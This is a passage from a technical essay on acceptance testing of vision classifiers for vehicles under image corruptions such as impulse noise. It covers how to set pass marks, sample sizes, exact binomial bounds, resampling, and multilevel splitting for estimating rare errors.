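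The crane comparison fails because a crane that holds a heavy load will also hold a lighter one of the same kind, whereas a classifier can fail at 4 per cent noise and recover at 5. More importantly, scattered dots are a different kind of corruption from coloured patches, stripes or a defect that stays in place for five frames, so handling one kind is weak evidence that a classifier can handle the others. A pass therefore does not establish a failure rate on the road, and a classifier that fails under such heavy noise may still be safe in service.

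An acceptance criterion can include an overload test if the test is labelled as one and has its own justification. The test should not be presented as representing camera failures, and it cannot replace tests that use the realistic disturbances described in the draft ISO standard.

### When impulse noise is fair, and what to do otherwise

Impulse noise is a fair model when errors affect fully processed, uncompressed pixels after the last check, appear in different places in each frame, produce nearly black or white values, and occur at about the tested rate. Faulty memory in the computer that runs the classifier might meet these conditions. A modified version also suits a monochrome factory camera without defect correction. Such a camera has no colour mosaic, so a hot pixel remains a single pixel. For this camera, the tester should use only bright specks, keep them in the same places in every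 frame, and base their number on measurements.

For most colour cameras, it is better to put the defects into raw images and let the product process them:

1. Record raw sequences with the product's own camera, by day and by night, and save the exposure time, gain and temperature of each frame.
2. Draw a map of defects for an old camera, with random positions and a number based on measurements or on the growth formula. Include some close pairs on purpose.
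3. Give each defect a leakage rate and, where appropriate, an offset.
4. In each frame, add the amount that the hot-pixel equation gives for that frame's exposure and gain, adjust the leakage for temperature, and cap the result at saturation.
5. Keep the map for the whole sequence. Repeat the test with other maps, each of which represents another camera.
6. Run the frames through the product's own image signal processor, with defect correction switched on, and then through the classifier.

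Real defect maps are better than simulated ones. Chapman's group obtains them by taking pictures with the sensor covered, at exposures from 1/125 of a second to 4 seconds. A pixel that grows steadily brighter with longer exposure is hot, and a spot that appears in only one picture is an upset or noise. The researchers pause between shots to let the sensor cool. A vehicle tester should instead keep the sensor at its working temperature and use cameras that have spent years on the road, if the maker can supply them.

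Many suppliers sell the camera and its processor as a sealed unit, so the buyer may need a contract clause that requires a way to feed in recorded raw frames. If the supplier refuses, the tester can still add the nine-pixel pattern to finished images, at fixed positions and with a strength suited to each frame's exposure. The added pattern doesn't go through defect correction, so the test will usually overstate the effect of isolated defects.

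## Setting the pass mark

ISO's draft on statistical robustness tests obliges an organisation to set and justify its thresholds, but gives no numbers. Five kinds of pass mark are in use or under discussion:

| Pass mark | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | Counts the errors that can cause harm | The number still needs a reason |
| Maximum performance drop | Isolates the effect of the corruption | A classifier that is poor on clean images can pass |
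| Comparison with a reference model | Requires no safety analysis | The reference may itself be unsafe |
| Human performance | Ties the test to what people can see | Requires experiments, and people may be the wrong yardstick |
| Tolerable hazard rate | Links the number to harm | Requires data that few testers have |

For a product that brakes a car, the pass mark should be based on the tolerable hazard rate, even if some of the inputs to that rate are rough estimates. The tester converts the rate into a minimum accuracy and can use the other methods to choose the corruption severity or to catch a bad software update.

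### Minimum accuracy and maximum drop

With a pass mark of 90 per cent accuracy under 5 per cent impulse noise, a sign classifier may misread at most one noisy sign in ten. This rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't show why one in ten is acceptable. It also doesn't measure how much the noise reduces accuracy. One classifier may score 91 per cent with and without noise, while another falls from 97 to 91. Both pass, although the noise triples the second classifier's errors and slightly more noise might make it fail.

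A limit on the drop would catch this, but it can favour a worse classifier. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) trained versions of one network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, each with a different amount of random noise. They measured the drop as a share of clean accuracy. The network trained with the most noise did best by this measure, because its accuracy rose from 82.0 per cent on clean images to 84.2 per cent on noisy ones. The accuracy of a network trained with about half as much noise fell from 88.6 to 88.3 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the drop would reject this second network, although it was more accurate on both clean and noisy images.

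A criterion that limits the drop in accuracy must specify how to calculate it, since a fall from 97 to 91 per cent is 6 percentage points but 6.2 per cent of the clean accuracy.

### Why a score relative to AlexNet cannot show safety

The mean corruption error (mCE) is ImageNet-C's summary score, which compares a classifier's errors with AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate it from *E*(*f*, *c*), the error rate of classifier *f* under corruption *c*, averaged over the five severities:

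$$\text{CE}(f,c)=\frac{E(f,c)}{E(\text{AlexNet},c)}\qquad \text{mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}(f,c)$$

Dividing a classifier's error rate by a baseline classifier's error rate on the same corruption adjusts for difficulty, because fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the score is the classifier's average error rate.

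AlexNet misclassifies 92.3 per cent of the impulse-noise images. ResNet-50's corruption error for impulse noise is 83 per cent, which means it misclassifies 77 per cent of these images (83 per cent of 92.3). Equal corruption errors can also correspond to different error rates. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77 per cent for both JPEG compression and pixelation, but it misclassifies 47 per cent of the compressed images and 55 per cent of the pixelated ones. Converting all 15 of its corruption errors to error rates gives an average of about 61 per cent.

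A buyer who required a corruption error of 10 per cent for impulse noise would still accept errors on 9 per cent of the images. The formula also doesn't account for the safety consequences of those errors, such as whether the misclassified object is a stop sign, how much braking distance is left or whether an accident could result.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object that dividing by a reference model's error replaces one arbitrary scale with another that reflects the peculiarities of a single network. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, still computes the mCE this way over 49 corruptions, but with a different reference model, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones. It uses the mCE only to rank models, and assesses deployment risk by the worst-case drop and the rate of severe failures.

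If products had to match the best published model, the pass mark would rise whenever a better model was published. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, reported the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models it compared, but that result did not make products that had matched the previous leader any more dangerous.

Comparing an update with a reference model makes sense when the reference is already on the road and other evidence has shown it to be safe enough. The tester can then require that the update's accuracy under noise be no more than, say, 1 percentage point lower. Every update should be compared with the originally approved version, because ten updates that are each a point worse than their predecessor add up to a loss of ten points.

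### The British stop-sign example

BSI's example for ISO/PAS 8800, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), shows how a manufacturer might work down from a hazard to a test result. It follows a camera-based detector that finds road signs for a self-driving car. The table lists the steps and the example's support for each.

| Step | Figure | Support |
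|---|---|---|
| Stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles | Not stated | Names the kind of safety analysis, without showing one |
| Frames with a correct detection when a stop sign is within 80 metres | 95% | Names the factors, without a calculation |
| Mean average precision for stop signs | At least 0.90 | Assumed |
| Conditions in which this must hold | Six features, such as rain, fog and glare | Argued from the surroundings, with measurable levels only for glare and obstruction |
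| Haze up to which the chosen model reaches 0.90 | 0.5 | Measured, but with no link to real fog |

Dividing the tolerated number of misses by the number of stop signs the car meets in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing one sign. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. A rough check suggests that this distance is long enough for moderate speeds. With a one-second delay and comfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 80 metres from about 43 miles an hour, but from 60 it needs about 147 metres.

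The 95 per cent per-frame detection rate is harder to relate to the number of missed signs, because a detector can reach it while missing every frame on one approach in twenty. If the car meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles, such a detector would miss 25 of them. The requirement therefore also needs a limit on consecutive missed frames.

The detector must also place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The requirement on false alarms is ambiguously worded, but it appears to allow a false stop sign in up to 1 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second that could mean 18 a minute, so the car cannot rely on a single frame when deciding to brake.

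Hawkins then combines all three requirements into one number, the mean average precision. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms and never finds the rest has an average precision of 0.90, but it breaks the 95 per cent rule because it detects signs in only 90 per cent of frames. Hawkins states that the manufacturer must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the three original requirements, but the example does not include that proof.

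The detector must reach 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible in practice. The levels of rain and fog are "none", "low", "med" and "high", without visibility ranges in metres to define them, so two testers could disagree about which level a photograph shows.

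Fog is especially difficult for this camera, so the example includes a requirement to prove that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The example reports no test of drivers; engineers instead added artificial haze to images and used a tool called DeepCert to find where the detector's score fell below 0.90. The selected model's score stayed at or above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. It is unclear whether that setting corresponds to low, medium or high fog, or whether the model meets its requirement.

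Hawkins suggests that one way to deal with a shortfall is to renegotiate the requirement so that the vehicle operates only up to a certain level of fog. The haze result then becomes an operating limit instead of a pass or fail. This works only if the engineers express the limit as a quantity the vehicle can measure while driving.

### From a hazard rate to errors per image

An aviation example includes some of the arithmetic missing from the British one. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives requirements for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots watch for the signs anyway, so losing a warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Based on an analysis of the system's possible failures, the sign detector is allowed a failure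 probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, assuming two signs on an average flight of four hours.

The detector examines 12 images on each approach and confirms a sign if it detects the sign in enough of them. The table shows how often the detector may miss the sign in a single image under three illustrative confirmation rules, if misses are independent and the chance of failing to confirm a sign must stay below 2 in 10,000.

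| Detections needed out of 12 | Tolerable miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 10 | 1% |

The same hazard rate can thus require a per-image detection rate of 51, 88 or 99 per cent, so a tester cannot judge whether 90 per cent is enough without knowing how the product combines its images. An easy confirmation rule also lets more false alarms through. The figures assume that misses are independent. If dirt on the lens spoiled all 12 images on one approach in a thousand, the system would miss signs at least five times as often as allowed.

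Pai assumes that the camera works normally. To cover corrupted images, the tester has to divide the tolerated misses between normal and degraded conditions. If *q* is the share of approaches with noisy images, the overall probability of missing a sign is

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-q)\,m_{\text{clean}}+q\,m_{\text{noisy}}$$

where the two *m* are the probabilities of missing a sign in each condition. Suppose a car may miss 1 stop sign in 10,000 and uses up half of this allowance in normal conditions. If noise affects 1 approach in 1,000, the car may miss 5 per cent of the signs on noisy approaches. If noise affects 1 approach in 100, it may miss only 0.5 per cent.

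The pass mark therefore depends on how often the camera fails, but Ceccarelli and Secci could not find reliable failure rates. A pass mark based on a cautious upper estimate is still better than a round number such as 90 per cent, because the buyer can see the assumption and replace it when field data arrive.

### What people can still see

Hu and colleagues want classifiers to cope with any corruption that people can cope with, so they base the strength of the corruption on what people can handle. To pass, a classifier must show no drop in performance.

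The selection started with 50 image transformations from ImageNet-C and the Albumentations library. Of these, 45 matched a hazard in the CV-HAZOP checklist, and 31 of the 45 could vary continuously. Taking one per checklist entry left the eight in the table below, which do not include impulse noise.

The same setting can affect two pictures very differently. Extra brightness improves a dark photograph and spoils a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure severity by the visual change Δᵥ between an original image *x* and its altered version *x′*:

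$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image}\\ 1-\text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the information in the original image a viewer can still extract from the altered one. A visual change of 1 means that the viewer can extract none of it.

About 2,000 people recruited online viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. There were 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each transformation, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Five people judged each picture, which produced 80,000 answers. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by visual change and used a statistical test to find the point where people began to do worse. The human-tolerated range runs from zero visual change to that point.

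| Transformation | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter (random colour changes) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of 0.87, so anyone using these limits should check them against the published data. The limits also apply only to similar pictures. For CIFAR-10's tiny images, the limit for correct answers under frost drops from 0.84 to 0.61.

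A larger experiment can detect smaller losses in participants' accuracy, so with this method it would tend to place the limit at a lower visual change and make the classifier's test easier, even though people's eyesight had not changed. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a loss counts, for example 2 percentage points. Drivers can also look at a sign for longer than the fifth of a second that participants had, so they may tolerate more degradation.

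### The allowed margin

To check a classifier, Hu and colleagues compare its accuracy on original images with its accuracy on images altered within the tolerated range. For ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise, they drew 200 random batches of 50 images. The network answered the car question correctly for 99.53 per cent of the originals and 99.08 per cent of the noisy images. The estimated drop was 0.0045, with a standard error of 0.0061. The upper end of the one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is

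$$0.0045+1.645\times0.0061=0.0145$$

To pass, this upper bound must be zero or less, so ResNet-50 fails. None of the 13 networks in the study met the requirements.

This is partly due to the rule itself. A classifier whose true accuracy is the same with and without noise passes only if its estimated accuracy rises under noise by at least 1.645 standard errors, which happens by chance about 5 per cent of the time. More test images would not help, because the required gain shrinks in proportion to the random variation in the estimate. With a standard error of 0.0061, the required gain is 1 percentage point. ResNet-50 could not achieve that, because its clean accuracy is already 99.53 per cent.

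The remedy is an allowed margin, the largest drop that the buyer is willing to accept. The classifier passes if the upper bound is no higher than this margin δ:

$$\hat\Delta+1.645\times\text{SE}\le\delta$$

ResNet-50 passes with a margin of 2 percentage points, because 1.45 is less than 2. At the same standard error, a classifier with no true drop would pass about 95 per cent of the time, and one with a true drop of 2 points would pass only 5 per cent of the time. With a margin of 1 point, the classifier with no true drop would pass only half the time, and the tester would need more images to give it a good chance of passing. Medical researchers use the same kind of margin to show that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than an old one.

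As with any pass mark, the buyer has to set the margin in advance and justify it. Even a 2-point drop in accuracy would multiply ResNet-50's errors by more than five, because it gets only 0.47 per cent of the clean images wrong.

### The whole range of visual change

Hu and colleagues' rule gives one average for the whole tolerated range. A later study by members of the same group, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared people and networks at every level of visual change. The researchers recruited 7,718 people and tested 14 corruptions, including impulse noise. As before, participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, but they now chose among 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals.

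Shen and colleagues plot accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1, with one curve for people and one for each network. Their main score, the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index, is

$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{A_{h>m}}{A_h}$$

*A*ₕ is the area under the human curve, and *A*ₕ﹥ₘ is the area between the curves wherever people do better than the network. A score of 1 means the network is nowhere worse than people. A second index measures how far the network outperforms people, so better performance in heavy noise cannot offset worse performance in light noise.

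Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks scored 1 for accuracy, but three scored 1 for giving the same answer before and after the corruption. These three were also more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. Over all the corruptions, no network matched human accuracy across the full range, and the gap was widest for blur.

The continuous scale also shows that ImageNet-C's impulse noise covers only 38.5 per cent of the range of visual change. Shen and colleagues' own impulse-noise images cover 64.1 per cent. Few of these images are at the mild end, so a curve fitted from the clean accuracy fills in that part of the range.

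An HMRI of 0.95 is hard to interpret as a pass mark. If the area under the human curve is 0.8, the network's total shortfall is 0.04. That could be 4 percentage points across the whole range or 40 points over a tenth of it, which would be far more dangerous if real noise fell in that tenth. A better criterion would require the network's accuracy to stay within an allowed margin of human accuracy at each level of visual change up to a stated limit.

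People's performance curves for impulse, Gaussian, shot and uniform noise were statistically indistinguishable. A tester could therefore provisionally use Hu and colleagues' limit of 0.91 for Gaussian noise as the limit for impulse noise, without running another experiment with people. The classifier would still have to be tested on impulse noise, because networks reacted differently to Gaussian and uniform noise when the noise was heavy.

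The most severe corruptions are of little use for acceptance testing. Xu and colleagues sorted 65 combinations of distortion and strength into four groups by how much they reduced human accuracy. In the hardest group, people did no better than guessing, though the group's exact boundary is uncertain because only four participants saw each combination.

### A limit drawn from the data

Siedel and colleagues set the strength of the noise from the dataset alone. They find the two most similar images with different labels, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single colour value, and call the distance between them the class separation. The noise limit is half the class separation. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair differs by 54 steps out of 255, so the limit is 27 steps.

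If noise changes no value by more than 27 steps, the sets of noisy versions of two differently labelled images can touch but never overlap. In theory, a perfect classifier could therefore still tell them apart, so any loss of accuracy is avoidable. The accuracy of the network trained without noise fell from 91.7 to 59.3 per cent.

The limit is easy to calculate and gives the drop a clear meaning, but an avoidable error is not necessarily a dangerous one. The same network's score fell from 84.1 per cent at 13 steps to 76.7 at 18 and 37.5 at 38, with no visible break at the limit of 27. Siedel and colleagues point this out and recommend testing with the corruptions of the actual application where these are known.

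The limit also depends on a single pair of images. One photograph that appears twice with different labels would reduce it to zero, and adding images to the collection can lower the limit but never raise it. The limit is useless in this form for salt-and-pepper noise, because turning one mid-grey value black or white changes that value by about 128 steps. A speck that no driver would notice therefore exceeds the limit.

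### Is human ability the right standard?

Human eyesight is a sensible guide to how severe the test corruptions should be for a road-sign classifier, because road signs are made for human eyes. It is less convincing as a pass mark for the whole product. If a car has an accurate map, the map may include a stop sign that the camera misses, so the classifier could be worse than a person at reading signs without making the car less safe. But if the car relies on the camera alone, its classifier may need to be better than a person, since human drivers also use memory, road layout and the behaviour of other traffic.

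When a task has no natural human counterpart, the pass mark has to be based on the hazard. For example, a camera that stops a robot when someone approaches must watch without a break for years, so the attention of a tired human guard would be too low a standard.

People and networks with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that people mostly agree with one another more than with networks about which distorted images are difficult. A supervisor who expects trouble in fog may therefore be unprepared for an error on a sign that looks clear. A million cars with the same software can also all misread the same sign, which would not happen with a million human drivers.

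Comparing only recognition rates ignores how people adapt when they cannot see well. In thick fog, a competent driver may miss as many signs at 80 metres as the British detector does, but will slow down enough to respond to signs seen at 30 metres. A car that matches the driver's recognition rate but keeps its speed is not as safe as the driver.

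## How many images to test and how to decide pass or fail

A sign classifier whose true accuracy under impulse noise is exactly 90 per cent would label at least 910 of 1,000 noisy photographs correctly in about 16 per cent of tests, purely by chance. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what probability of a misleading result is acceptable, and use it to work out how many photographs to test and how many errors to allow.

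### The binomial model

Each photograph is a trial that ends in a right or a wrong label. If the tester draws *n* photographs independently and at random from the domain, and the classifier's error rate over that domain is *p*, the probability of at most *k* errors is

$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Some photographs can be harder than others, because *p* is the average over the domain.

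After a test with *k* errors, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors equals 5 per cent. The classifier passes if this bound is no higher than the error rate the buyer tolerates. "95 per cent confidence" means that a classifier whose true error rate is at or above the tolerated rate passes at most 5 per cent of the time, not that a classifier that has passed is 95 per cent likely to be good enough.

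To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 without a single error in the test, the tester needs enough photographs that a classifier with exactly that rate would rarely get through:

$$0.999^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}=2994.2$$

The test therefore needs 2,995 photographs. If a test of *n* photographs produces no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by *n*. Software often computes a two-sided interval, with 2.5 per cent at each end. A tester who used its upper limit by mistake would need 3,688 photographs.

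To show accuracy above 95 per cent with 1,000 photographs, the tester sets *p* to 0.05 and finds the largest *k* that keeps the sum at or below 5 per cent. The probability of 38 or fewer errors is 4.4 per cent, and the probability of 39 or fewer is 6.0 per cent. The classifier therefore passes if it makes at most 38 errors, a measured accuracy of at least 96.2 per cent.

### The risk of rejecting a good classifier

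Factories have long inspected deliveries this way. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan by its sample size and acceptance number, which is the maximum number of defects allowed in a passing sample. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad delivery, commonly 10 per cent, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one, commonly 5 per cent. The calculations above set only the consumer's risk. The next table shows how often classifiers of different quality would pass.

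| Plan | Error rate at the limit | Half the limit | A tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 5%: 1,000 images, at most 38 errors | 4.4% | over 99% | practically 100% |
| Limit 0.1%: 2,995 images, no errors | 5.0% | 22% | 74% |
| Limit 0.1%: 4,742 images, at most 1 error | 5.0% | 31% | 92% |

The error-free plan uses the fewest photographs to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, but it rejects a quarter of the classifiers whose true error rate is one-tenth of that limit. Allowing one error requires 1,747 more photographs and reduces the share of these classifiers rejected to 8 per cent.

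The tester must choose between these plans before the test. Adding the other 1,747 photographs only if one error turns up in the first 2,995 gives the classifier a second chance to pass. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time.

### Is the exact bound worth its price?

*Proportion Confidence Limits*, a software manual from the US standards institute NIST, states that the "exact" method is not more accurate than some approximations, and uses the Wilson formula by default. The exact method guarantees at least the stated confidence, so it usually provides more and needs more data. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) calculates how much longer the intervals are and how much larger the samples must be.

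The exact method's guarantee is worth having in an acceptance test. With Wilson's formula, 2,703 photographs classified without an error are enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. But a classifier with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 6.7 per cent chance of classifying them all correctly, which is more than the 5 per cent risk the buyer agreed to. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which requires guaranteed error rates for a perception system, uses the exact method for the same reason.

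### Seventy-five copies of one photograph

A tester with 1,000 photographs can apply 15 corruptions at five severities and get 75,000 results. If none of them is an error, the formula for independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.004 per cent on the error rate. That bound is far too low, because the 75 results from each photograph are not independent. The classifier will probably read most copies of a large, clean, well-lit sign, but if a branch hides half the sign, many copies will fail together.

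The correlation ρ measures how strongly the results for two copies of the same photograph go together. Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent. If the copies were independent, both would be wrong 1 per cent of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 both are wrong 5.5 per cent of the time. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, for pupils who share a class. With *m* copies per photograph it is

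$$DE=1+(m-1)\rho$$

For 75 copies and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1 + 74 × 0.5 = 38. The 75,000 results therefore give about as much information as 75,000 / 38, or 1,974, independent ones. Extra copies hardly help, because at this correlation even a million copies of a photograph give no more information than two independent trials. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the tester should estimate the correlation from a pilot test on other photographs. In education, the correlation is mostly between 0 and 0.2, but copies of one photograph have far more in common than pupils in one class.

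The design effect is good for planning, but the tester should not put 1,974 into the exact formula as if it were a real count. It is cleaner to use each photograph once, with one randomly chosen noise pattern, or to count a photograph as failed if any of its copies fails. *TRUST* (2026), a method for dismissing healthy cases in breast cancer screening, similarly combines all the images from one examination into a single score and applies the exact bound only to whole cases. With 1,000 photographs and no failed copy, the second method gives a bound of 0.3 per cent on the share of photographs with at least one failing copy, which is a stricter measure than the error rate per copy.

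Photographs can also depend on each other. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, possibly all on one road. If the test is meant to measure how well a car handles stop signs in general, each approach to a new sign counts as one trial. Approaches from the same drive may still not be independent, because they can share the weather, the camera and the dirt on its lens.

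### Resampling by photograph or by drive

When the tester wants to use all the copies, the bootstrap gives a confidence limit that respects these dependencies:

1. Keep all the results for one photograph together.
2. From the 1,000 photographs, draw 1,000 at random, putting each back after drawing it. Some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the accuracy over all the copies of the drawn photographs.
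4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The accuracy that 5 per cent of the repetitions fall below is the lower limit.

If the photographs come from 40 drives, the tester draws 40 whole drives with replacement instead of drawing individual photographs. ISO's draft on statistical robustness tests describes a different bootstrap, in which the developer retrains the network on each resampled dataset. That method measures how much the training depends on the data, and nobody can use it on a sealed product because the network can't be retrained.

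The bootstrap is unreliable when the test contains no errors or covers only a handful of drives. With no errors in the test, every resample is also free of errors, so the bootstrap gives perfect accuracy with no uncertainty. In either case, the tester can return to the exact bound and count each drive as a single pass or fail. If 20 drives contain no errors, the tester can conclude only that fewer than 14 per cent of drives contain one.

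When the limit is on the performance drop, the tester must also keep each photograph's clean and noisy results paired. In the earlier example, noise made 65 correct labels wrong and 5 wrong labels correct, so accuracy fell by 6 percentage points. The standard error of that drop is 0.8 points, and its upper 95 per cent confidence limit is 7.3 points. If the maximum allowed drop is 7 points, the classifier passes on the measured drop alone, which is the test in ISO's draft, but fails when sampling error is included.

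### Deciding over 75 cells

Fifteen corruptions at five severities form a grid of 75 cells, each with its own test. One option is to accept the classifier only if it passes every test. Berger, in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, analysed this rule for products that must meet several standards at once, and found that the consumer's risk stays at the level set for the single tests. If the classifier is unacceptable in even one cell, say heavy fog, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test, and the other 74 tests can only lower its chance of being accepted. The tester can therefore use 95 per cent confidence in each cell without correcting for the number of cells.

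The supplier bears the cost. A sound classifier that passes each cell 99 per cent of the time passes all 75 with probability

$$0.99^{75}\approx 0.47$$

if the cells are independent. Using the same photographs in every cell usually makes the results rise and fall together, which raises this figure, though never above 99 per cent. To give a sound classifier a 95 per cent chance overall, each cell would need a pass rate of 99.93 per cent.

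Larger samples can give a classifier whose error rate is below the limit a good chance of passing every cell. With 1,000 photographs per cell and a limit of 5 per cent, a classifier with an error rate of 3 per cent in every cell passes each one about 94 per cent of the time. If the cells are independent, it passes all 75 less than 1 per cent of the time. It would need well over 2,000 photographs per cell to have a good chance of passing them all. Every cell can use the same photographs, because the argument about the consumer's risk does not require independent cells.

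A better remedy is to remove unnecessary cells, such as those for corruptions that the product's camera cannot produce. Repeating a failed cell until it passes is not a remedy, because a classifier exactly at the limit would pass within two attempts nearly 10 per cent of the time.

Averaging scores across cells avoids the problem of many tests, but it can hide a severe failure in one cell. A classifier that scores 97 per cent in 74 cells and 20 per cent in the last averages 96 per cent. It would meet an average pass mark of 95 per cent while misreading four out of five signs in one condition. An average is therefore acceptable only as an extra figure.

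The results do need a correction if engineers use the error bounds for all 75 cells to calculate the vehicle's overall risk, because all the bounds then have to be right at once. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by the number of conditions. With 75 cells, each bound may have only a 0.067 per cent chance of being wrong, and an error-free test needs 7,310 photographs per cell instead of 2,995 to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

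The same applies to anyone who tries several rules and keeps one that passes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares many rules for deciding which of a classifier's answers to trust. In one setting, its chosen rules accepted 178 images without an error, and the corrected bound on the error rate was 4.8 per cent. For a single rule fixed beforehand, the 95 per cent bound would have been 1.7 per cent.

### Estimating very rare errors

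Sometimes a tester needs to know how likely random noise is to make the classifier misread one particular photograph of a stop sign. If only one noise pattern in a billion causes an error, plain sampling is impractical. Showing that the error rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion noisy copies with no errors, or 35 days of testing at 1,000 images a second.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a technique called multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score *s* that shows how close the classifier is to an error, such as the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The score is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero when it errs. The method then works as follows:

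1. Make, for example, 10,000 noisy copies of the photograph and calculate their scores.
2. Set the first level so that the worst 10 per cent of the copies, those closest to an error, lie above it.
3. Discard the others and duplicate the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change the noise in each copy slightly at random, many times over, and reject any change that takes the score back below the level. The copies become different from each other but stay close to an error.
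5. Set the next level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero.

The probability of an error is the product of the shares that survive:

$$P(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

The first level, *L*₀, is minus infinity and the last is zero. If 10 per cent survive in each of eight rounds and 40 per cent of the copies are errors in the ninth, the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or 4 in a billion. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) starts from the same product to study the method's statistical error. If errors are impossible, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report an estimate of zero.

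Splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already determined which of 500 properties of this network could be violated, and 172 could. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172. Plain sampling missed the 8 with the rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples for each property. A typical run of splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On larger image classifiers, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

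Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test. The user sets a critical probability, and the procedure tests whether the chance of an error is below it. It keeps as few as two noisy copies of the photograph. At each step it discards the copy further from an error, duplicates the other, and changes the duplicate at random while keeping it at least as close to an error as the discarded one. With two copies, a step typically multiplies the remaining probability by about 0.6. Reaching 1 in 10 billion takes about 46 steps on average, and the procedure requires 64 error-free steps to certify the photograph with 99 per cent confidence.

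For ResNet-50 and a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the procedure needed about 1,500 calls to the network per photograph, whereas plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁵. Of 100 photographs that the network had classified correctly, the procedure certified 81 under weak noise and 59 under noise three times as strong.

In theory, a photograph whose error probability is at or above the critical value gets a certificate at most 1 per cent of the time, or whatever risk the user has set. This guarantee is exact only if each new copy is drawn independently from all the noise patterns above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that their copies get closer to meeting this condition as the number of random changes grows, but the experiments used only 20 to 40 changes per step. In a trial on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the procedure certified 9 of 225 cases in which a formal verifier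 did not confirm the property. Tit and colleagues count these as false certificates and attribute them to a critical probability that was still too high. The same result would also occur if the random changes never reached an isolated region of errors.

ISO's draft cites both methods and acknowledges that such approaches are not sound, meaning they can certify a network that has a violation. Its claim that they "can explore the entire input space" is too strong, given those nine cases.

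Both methods need the classifier's scores or probabilities for the labels. A label alone shows only whether the classifier was right or wrong, so it provides no intermediate levels. Rounding confidence to whole per cents, as a product might, also causes trouble because many copies then get the same score. Neither method needs gradients, although they could speed up the search.

The published image experiments used small uniform changes to every pixel. For impulse noise, the tester could keep one random number for each colour value, as in the search for the smallest failing amount, and redraw a few of these numbers at each change. This version should be checked against plain sampling, at a noise level where errors are common, before it is relied on.

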